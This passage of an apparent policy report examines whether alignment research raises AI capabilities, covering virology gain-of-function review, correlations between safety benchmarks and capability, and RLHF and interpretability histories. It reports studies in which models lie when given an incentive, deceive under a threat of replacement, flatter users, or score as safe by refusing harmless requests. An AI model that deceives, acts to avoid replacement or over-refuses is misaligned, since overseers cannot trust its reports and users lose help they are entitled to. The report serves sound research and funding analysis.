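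To detect relabeling, a funder could compare each winning proposal with the applicant's earlier papers, using a similarity measure like the one Myers used for NIH calls. A proposal would be suspicious if it described nearly the same experiments as the applicant's last three papers but added the word "alignment" to each aim. But a scientist who has spent years studying how asbestos damages the lungs might propose similar experiments with carbon nanotubes, and a safety program needs exactly that expertise. Someone with technical knowledge would therefore have to read the suspicious proposals.

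An audit of this kind would show whether an alignment program was paying for alignment research, but not whether the research raised capabilities. The hospital team's self-correcting model, for example, would easily pass GAO's test. Critics of AI safety benchmarks similarly warn that a benchmark labeled as safety can mostly measure capabilities.

### Dual-use review in virology, 2014 to 2025

Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other infectious agents in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do it to predict how a virus might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. But an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or someone could misuse the published results.

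In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and it asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency later exempted 10 of them as acceptable or important enough to continue.

The White House published guidance for a permanent review process in January 2017. The US health department adopted its version that December, and the NIH lifted the pause. A proposal first had to pass the usual scientific review. If the NIH could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use an especially dangerous form of a potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the proposal to a committee in the health department. The committee weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation. The NIH then decided whether to fund the work.

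The committee reviewed only three projects in its first few years. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether very few proposals were dangerous or the NIH should have referred more, because they couldn't see the proposals it had not referred. In 2023, GAO criticized the health department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant, much as it had criticized the guidance on nanotechnology 15 years earlier.

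The government published a broader policy in May 2024. It combined the review of potential pandemic pathogens with older rules on dual-use biology, and it required scientists and their institutions to look for risks before the funding agency made its decision. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

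The US government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that the government had also stopped some antibody research that didn't directly involve pathogens.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what the research could lead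 to.

The policy names seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread. It bans federal funding for research that aims at one of them, achieves it or has "a substantial risk" of achieving it, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that merely could produce such an outcome is "potential" gain-of-function research. The government can still fund it after a review concludes that it doesn't meet the definition of banned research.

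Several people make decisions before any money is paid out:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal involves banned or potential gain-of-function research. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyze its risks and benefits before applying.
2. The institution certifies that the application is accurate.
3. The funding agency checks the scientist's answer for every proposal it is considering, and looks for risks that the scientist missed.
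4. A single review body for the whole government examines potential gain-of-function proposals, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. The funding agency then decides.

The policy calls the review body an "independent third party," but federal agencies set it up and its members include government officials, so it is independent of the agency that wants to fund the project but not of the government. Each year, it can also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said their work raised no concern. These checks could help show how many risky proposals never reach the reviewers, a question the 2017 framework left open.

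Scientists must also keep checking their work after they receive funding. If a project might have become banned research, they must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

In late 2026, the new system was not yet fully in place. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the rules were due to begin in mid-November. But the policy sets two different deadlines for the agencies' instructions, 120 days and 180 days, and the later one falls in January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both the instructions and the review body exist, so the 40 suspended projects could remain on hold into 2027.

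### Arguments over the definitions

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation think the vague wording could make the rules more confusing. One of them, Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice, 虎嗅网 reports. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

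The policy's text supports Lipsitch's concern. Banned research has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, while potential gain-of-function research could lead to one. An outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood," but the policy doesn't define when that likelihood becomes a substantial risk. Experts might disagree about whether a 5 percent chance qualifies, and that judgment determines whether the project gets a review or a ban.

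A footnote adds to the uncertainty. It says that some of this research will help develop medical treatments and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. A lenient reviewer could use it to approve a project that a strict reviewer would consider banned. A scientist who guesses wrong could lose five years of funding, so the safest choice may be to study something else.

ASM, the main US professional society for microbiologists, argued that the policy's broad categories would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should instead fund safer laboratories and training. Infectious disease experts made a similar point in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026). These critics have an interest in continued funding, but they also know best which useful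 projects might fall under the ban. The policy is too new for anyone to have measured how much useful research it prevents or how much risk it removes.

### Why the virology model fits AI poorly

A virology review looks for a few projects that could do enormous harm. In alignment research, the usual worry is an ordinary improvement, such as a method that makes training 1 percent cheaper. These improvements may be common, and a reviewer may see no sign of them in the proposal. The following invented numbers show how much this matters:

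| | Virology program | Alignment program |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proposals that would have the unwanted result | 5 | 400 |
| Of these, how many reviewers catch | 4 | 200 |
| Harmless proposals that reviewers flag by mistake | 40 | 120 |
| Unwanted results that reviewers miss | 1 | 200 |

The virology reviewers have flagged only 44 proposals, 40 of them wrongly. With so few flagged, the government can examine each one closely, and preventing a single disaster could justify the whole effort.

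The alignment reviewers are right more often, but their review is less useful. If the funder rejected all 320 flagged proposals, it would lose almost a third of its program. Of the 680 left, 200 would still raise capabilities, so the spillover rate would fall only from 40 to 29 percent. The alignment results lost with the rejected projects could easily be worth more than the small spillovers prevented.

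The virology model works better for AI projects whose danger is visible in advance. For example, some alignment researchers train models to deceive people so they can study how deception develops and how to detect it. A reviewer can see this in the proposal and ask how the team will keep the model secure. A proposal to build a model with dangerous hacking skills would be similarly easy to spot.

Occasionally, an alignment project might also make AI systems far cheaper or more powerful. The stakes would resemble those in virology, but reviewers would struggle to identify such a project beforehand. The duty to report unexpected results could be more useful than the review of proposals, because the researchers may notice the improvement first. Even so, virologists have a list of outcomes to watch for, whereas AI researchers may not know that a method saves money until somebody tries it on a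 much larger model.

Both kinds of review also have limited reach. The 2026 policy governs federally funded research, and officials acknowledge that they would need a new law to stop the same work everywhere. Institutions that take federal money must still report risky research that others pay for, but an AI company that doesn't depend on public grants would have little reason to accept such a requirement. Rejected applicants could take their proposals to such a company, much as American stem cell scientists turned to partners abroad.

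## Statistical tests of whether AI safety benchmarks measure capabilities

Reviewers can only guess from a proposal whether a project will raise capabilities. But if the project aims for a higher score on a benchmark, a funder can check how existing models score on it. If the best scores all belong to the most capable models, the benchmark may mostly measure capabilities.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on dozens of benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for passing off capability improvements as safety progress. They suspected that companies do this for public relations and researchers do it to win grants, but gave no data on how often either happens. Most worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Some had helped create benchmarks in the study, including ones that did well on the check and ones that did badly.

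### One capability score for each model

For the study's main results, Ren and colleagues collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard tests of capabilities, including math problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so a single number per model could summarize most of the differences between the models.

They calculated that number with principal component analysis. The method first puts all the tests on the same scale, by counting each result in standard deviations above or below the average model. It then gives each test a weight:

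capability score = w₁ × (result on test 1) + w₂ × (result on test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (result on test 12)

The weights spread the models' scores as widely as possible. Their squares must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always spread the scores further. The weighted sum, called the first principal component, captured 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests. Scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

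The last step was to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a hospital has five models to choose from and tests them on drug facts and on admitting mistakes. Rank 1 is the best:

| Model | Capability | Drug facts | Admitting mistakes |
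|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the formula for n models is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/20. On drug facts, only B and C have ranks that differ, by one each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation with capability is 0.9. On admitting mistakes, Σd² is 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the correlation is 0.3.

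The hospital can expect a more capable model to know more drug facts, but has much less reason to expect it to admit more mistakes. Five models are too few to support a stronger conclusion, since a correlation of 0.3 or higher would come up about a third of the time even if the ranks for admitting mistakes were random.

### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues called a correlation low if it was below 0.4. For comparison, they noted that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.82. They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

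| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
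| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

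Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. The strong negative correlation for WMDP is almost inevitable, because a model that knows more chemistry also tends to know more dangerous chemistry. The result for sycophancy is more worrying, because knowing more should not in itself make a model flatter people.

These results would have been hard to predict from descriptions of the benchmarks. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS correlates positively with capabilities and MACHIAVELLI negatively. Among tests of whether models withstand attacks, an older one built from questions that had fooled earlier models had a correlation of 0.82, while the jailbreak tests had slightly negative correlations. A reviewer who read only that a project would make models "robust to attack" couldn't have known which kind of robustness it meant.

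Even the choice of formula can matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected Brier score at a given level of confidence is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right at that level. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09. Neither has any calibration error, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

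All 26 models were openly available and are now far behind the best systems. The correlations also depended on which models the study included. On one bias test, the correlation was −0.37 for chat models but 0.31 for 27 base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Results for newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest follow-up, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. It found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the relationship was strongly negative. These findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

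A clear example is BBQ, a bias benchmark whose accuracy score is often the only such result that companies report for a new model. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy does correlate more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

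A better test of honesty can change how scores relate to capabilities. TruthfulQA rewards true answers, so a model can score higher by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead puts models in situations that give them a reason to say something false, then asks them about the same facts in a neutral way. It counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

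The relationship between deception and capabilities varies with the task. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on tasks with and without a reason to deceive, such as a threat of replacement. When given such a reason, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 36 percent of tasks that involved using tools and 64 percent of coding tasks, compared with 67 and 28 percent for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Rankings also changed with the incentive. In long tasks, Grok 4.5 was the second most honest of the nine models without a reason to deceive, but the least honest with one. A funder could therefore find a different correlation between deception and capabilities just by changing the benchmark's instructions.

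The relationship between a safety benchmark and capabilities can also change over time. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in the next generation Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues about their study, had predicted that models would eventually become less sycophantic as their capabilities improved. Two generations of models from one company are weak evidence for this prediction.

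On other benchmarks, more capable models have been little or no safer. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency toward dangerous behavior, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which Ren and colleagues had tested as a safety benchmark, so researchers disagree about whether some benchmarks measure safety or capability.

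The 2024 study left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) has since tested how well people can understand the internal features of AI models that process images. A model's performance on vision tasks didn't predict how understandable its features were. This kind of interpretability therefore probably won't improve just because models do, which is a reason to fund it. The result doesn't show whether research to improve it would also raise capabilities.

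Several of these comparisons use few models, so their correlations may be unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first found that models that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of models. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight AI agents that operate phones, general capability had a correlation of 0.91 with one measure of safety and 0.24 with another.

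### From a correlation to a funding decision

In their forum post, adamk and colleagues advised safety researchers to work on problems that more capable models won't solve, and to leave the others to capabilities researchers. A scope exclusion at the US National Science Foundation rests on a similar idea. The argument for a funder goes roughly like this:

1. More capable models do better on a certain safety benchmark.
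2. This will also be true of future models.
3. Companies will keep making models more capable, with or without public alignment grants.
4. The benchmark measures the kind of safety that the funder cares about.
5. A funder should pay for results that wouldn't happen otherwise.
6. Therefore, the funder shouldn't pay for work whose main result would be a higher score on this benchmark.

This argument is about additionality. It doesn't show that work on the benchmark would also raise capabilities, because a team might raise the score in a way unrelated to why capable models do well.

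For example, the hospital team could train one model to say when a drug isn't mentioned in the patient's notes. Its truthfulness score might rise from 50 to 70 while its results on the 12 capability tests stay the same. That would show no sign of a capability spillover, however closely truthfulness and capabilities correlate across models. And a team working on an uncorrelated benchmark could still discover a cheaper way to train models. To check for spillover, a funder has to compare the same model before and after the new method is applied, on both safety and capabilities.

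Ren and colleagues discuss such comparisons but doubt that a rule requiring them would last. In their experience, researchers drop these rules once a benchmark becomes popular and there is pressure to raise scores by any means. A funder is better able to enforce the rule, because it can make the comparison a condition of the grant.

A commenter on the forum post, shash42, questioned whether past correlations reveal much about a benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable and have probably also had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability itself did not improve safety. Similarly, if companies began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. shash42 added that researchers could manipulate the result by choosing which models to include.

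adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and might not hold for future models. The reply was that they are still a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models improve, a question that funders need to answer somehow. adamk also suggested comparing only models built with similar techniques, which would partly deal with the problem of safety training.

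### Is safety that comes with capability worth less?

When a model helps a patient avoid a dangerous drug combination, the patient is equally safe whether the model was trained to be careful or just knew more pharmacology. Marking down a safety benchmark because capable models do well on it may therefore seem odd.

Ren and colleagues don't deny that such improvements are real, but they argue that the improvements will happen anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. They also point out that more capable models are more useful for building weapons, so overall risk can rise even as truthfulness improves.

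The first reply is convincing only if the funder can safely wait. If hospitals are already using a model that makes dangerous mistakes, and a better one is two years away, a grant that fixes the mistakes now could prevent a lot of harm.

The correlation test can also penalize successful research. According to adamk and colleagues, researchers would ideally find training methods that make safety improve along with capabilities. Suppose a grant produced such a method for honesty, and every company adopted it. The newest models would then be both the most capable and the most honest, and a reviewer who saw this correlation might conclude that honesty research had never needed public money. The test is therefore more useful for choosing new projects than for judging old ones.

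A high correlation can also mean that the benchmark is a poor test of the problem. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues used QuALITY and GPQA to represent it, and concluded that scalable oversight benchmarks mostly measure capabilities. But GPQA's creators meant its questions to be hard enough for experiments in which people try to get true answers from such a system. The system's own score on those questions doesn't measure how well people can do that. Ren and colleagues respond that current evaluations don't separate oversight from accuracy. That problem is a weak reason to stop funding scalable oversight research, and funders could better address it by funding a test that separates the two.

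### Uncorrelated benchmarks can be useless

Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. Random scores, for example, would have almost no correlation with capabilities. Later studies found some benchmarks that reward the wrong thing.

AgentHarm tests whether models will carry out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, though it was one of the least capable. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it cannot do the tasks. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behavior in records of other AI systems, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

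A model can also look safe by refusing everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Britain's AI Security Institute, analyzed eight safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of them also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A team could therefore raise a refusal score, without any capability spillover, by building a model that also refuses harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

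A funder needs evidence that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual test, which is whether two measures of the same thing correlate more with each other than with measures of other things. Despite its flaw, AgentHarm passed one check of this kind. After an adjustment for general knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 with those from a separate test of whether models give in to jailbreaks.

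Desai and colleagues found that tests of refusal or bias often correlated only weakly with other tests of the same concept. They caution that this doesn't prove the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate with each other. If so, a funder should specify which part it cares about.

### How much would the score rise without the grant?

The check takes fairly little computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips for their whole analysis, and they published the data. An applicant could run a proposed benchmark on a few dozen of the same models and compare the results with that data.

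Another commenter on the forum post, nostalgebraist, suggested that the slope matters more than the correlation. The slope is the number of points a score gains when capabilities increase by a given amount, which the correlation doesn't measure. If the most capable model scores 51 and the least capable scores 50, the correlation could be perfect and the funder would still have little to worry about.

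Suppose a team promises to raise the share of mistakes that models admit from 50 to 60 percent in two years. Among 25 existing models, the share rises by four percentage points for each extra point of capability score, and the best models have been gaining about one point of capability score a year. At those rates, the share would reach about 58 percent without the grant, so the team's work would need to add only two of the ten points. The funder could ask for a higher target or a different measure. If the share did not rise with capability score, the team's work would have to produce all ten points.

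This forecast depends on the next models following the same pattern as the last ones, and the two generations of Gemini did not. A funder would have to redo it whenever a new generation comes out, and a benchmark that looked like a good target at the start of a three-year grant might not be one by the end.

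## Case histories of alignment and interpretability work that improved AI systems

Case histories can show what companies did with an idea after researchers published it. Comparing scores across models can't show this, though it can show how a benchmark relates to capabilities. Two lines of research have long enough histories to follow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research and became a standard part of turning language models into products. Interpretability findings have also influenced how engineers design and train models, with smaller effects so far.

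### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Somebody has to define the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for a robot that should clean a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected this difficulty to the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives their makers didn't intend. Most of them worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, so companies paid for much of this research.

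Their solution was to learn the reward from people. A person watched two video clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

chance of preferring clip A to clip B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model gives two clips, A and B, the same score, it predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73 percent. The program then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

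OpenAI then applied the method to language. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper, used it for summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to train GPT-3, a model that had only learned to predict the next word of a text. Most of the prompts were requests that OpenAI's customers had typed into earlier versions of the trained model. The training had three steps:

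1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked the answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The result was InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's. The final training of the largest version took less than 2 percent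 of the computing used to train GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This is a good argument for alignment research, and it also gives companies a commercial reason to do it.

RLHF didn't make the small InstructGPT model more knowledgeable than the large GPT-3 model. It made models worse on several public tests, including translation and reading comprehension. The team reduced this loss by mixing in text like that used to train GPT-3, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. They wanted to keep the loss small because developers might not adopt an alignment method that makes a model less capable. This reasoning is sound, but it implies that the alignment methods most likely to spread are those that have no downside for developers or that help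 them.

In the invented program's g × m measure, g is the cost saving and m is the number of months by which RLHF arrived early. For pleasing OpenAI's customers, g was about 99 percent, because a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters did it better. For translation, g was zero or negative. The size of the spillover therefore depends mostly on m, which people disagree about.

### How soon would others have developed RLHF?

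Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper, later defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that more ambitious alignment methods build on RLHF, so somebody had to get the basic version working first. He also argued that RLHF had mattered little to AI companies' income, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language models as well as RLHF, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

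Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. One estimated that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of that. Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including big companies' internal spending, which made the increase only 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. If half of that was due to RLHF, the critic's estimate for RLHF alone was four to eight weeks.

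These are guesses, and Christiano was judging work that Christiano had helped create. But some of the claims behind them can be checked.

Christiano argued that imitation, the first of the three steps, works nearly as well as RLHF, but the InstructGPT results suggest a bigger difference. People preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation about 73 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 with helpful examples in its prompt 71 percent of the time. Both figures would be 50 percent if the substitutes were equally good. People preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 more often, 85 percent of the time, so a company without RLHF could still have offered a better product than plain GPT-3.

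The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023, as an example of a product without RLHF. Others blamed bad training instead, because the chatbot repeated itself more than some older models that also lacked RLHF. The example is weak evidence because both sides were guessing how Microsoft had trained it.

Researchers had worked on reinforcement learning from human ratings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues said their RLHF algorithm followed the same basic approach as one from 2012. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks. Before InstructGPT, other researchers had also used human feedback to train systems for translation, dialogue and writing stories. This work by others makes it unlikely that RLHF would have been delayed by many years without alignment researchers.

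However, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought training with expensive human judgments was impractical. The method also spread partly through people who had worked on it at OpenAI. Some went to Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on language, moved to DeepMind. The critic knew of no lab without such ties that had built its own version by the time ChatGPT was released.

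Other teams were right to work on making models follow instructions, but their method, training on collections of public language tasks, produced models that were much less useful to customers. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, people preferred the model trained by imitation to the resulting models at least 70 percent of the time.

A delay of six months to two years would fit this evidence, though nothing rules out a longer or shorter one. With g at 99, the spillover would score about 600 to 2,400, compared with 60 for the smaller results in the invented program.

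The benefits for alignment also depend on the delay. If companies would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons, alignment researchers would soon have had it too. Christiano conceded that most methods meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. Christiano considered this the most convincing argument that the work didn't have a large effect.

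### From induction heads to faster models

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with the words before it. If a text is twice as long, attention takes about four times as much computing.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, examined induction heads, which are small circuits inside attention that copy earlier patterns. If a patient's notes mention "Dr. Okafor" and "Dr." comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Dr." and predicts "Okafor." The paper linked these circuits to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text it is reading. In-context learning matters for safety because it makes a model's behavior after a long text harder to predict.

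The same year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this research to improve state space models, a competitor to the transformer. These models read a text in order and update a running summary of it, so the computation they need grows much more slowly with the text's length than a transformer's does. But they were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave them two small tests that the Anthropic researchers had linked to in-context learning. In one, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. In the other, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a," and had to answer "2."

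Two existing state space models, S4D and GSS, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing words across a text. They designed a new model, H3, to have both. The last column shows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better:

| Model | Marker test | Pairs test | Perplexity on web text |
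|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | Not reported | Not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | Not reported | Not reported | 19.6 |

Interpretability helped Fu and colleagues find the problem, but it deserves only part of the credit for the solution. They took H3's way of comparing words from linear attention, an earlier technique. One of the tests is also much older than the induction heads paper, since *Zoology* (2023) traces research on this kind of recall to 1969. H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, but GSS with two attention layers beat it by nearly as much, so most of the improvement didn't require the new design.

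In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalized H3 into a model called Hyena. They chose which properties of attention to keep using test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability," the study of models' internal mechanisms. Hyena matched a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20 percent less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, or pieces of words, its replacement for attention ran 100 times faster than highly optimized attention.

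These are real capability spillovers, and the papers acknowledge the connection. It is less clear how much they helped the leading AI companies. The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, and skeptics argued in 2023 that most clever changes to model design stop helping once models get much bigger. A 20 percent saving on a small model is weak evidence about the saving on one a thousand times larger.

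Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the field more credit, listing H3 along with a 2013 method that helped produce a leading image classifier and a discovery about "register tokens" that improved image-processing models. The list is probably generous, since Potts was defending interpretability against skeptics and counted informal analysis as interpretability. Even so, Potts couldn't name a success story for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part.

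### Whether to publish interpretability research

H3 and Hyena worried some alignment researchers, who began to debate whether to keep publishing interpretability work. Supporters of publication argued that alignment is too hard for a few closed teams to solve. Public papers bring in new researchers, give the field standing at universities and expose mistakes. They may also attract people who would otherwise work on capabilities.

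Opponents of publication answered that most people who read a machine learning paper care more about capabilities than alignment. A finding might improve models directly or give engineers an idea, as induction heads did. An interpretability tool might also speed up engineers' work by showing whether a model has learned a concept yet. Publication can't be undone, and a few papers probably account for most of the effect. A researcher's first five papers being harmless is therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be.

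Interpretability had done little for capabilities by early 2023. Supporters found this reassuring, but opponents thought it might only mean that interpretability didn't work very well yet, in which case capability spillovers would grow along with the safety benefits.

One proposed compromise was to show work with high capability potential to a small, trusted group first and publish everything else. Basic insights into how neural networks function would get the most caution, tools that only detect something less, and further examples of known kinds of circuits almost none. But researchers at different organizations had no established way to share results confidentially. Some also objected that secrecy would slow the field far more than it slowed capabilities.

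Another suggestion was to avoid the problem by choosing different projects. If a result would be too dangerous to publish, the researchers could probably have found a safer project that was just as useful for alignment. Some favored studying a model's values or its tendency to deceive over studying neural networks in general, since the narrower findings would be less useful for building better models. But a narrow project is less likely to uncover unexpected problems. Choosing safer projects suits a public funder better than secrecy does, because a funder chooses topics before there are results to keep secret.

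### Interpretability tools in training

Some detection tools have since proved useful for training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to find claims the model had probably made up. It then used the internal signals as the reward in reinforcement learning, which taught the model to correct itself when it was unsure of a fact.

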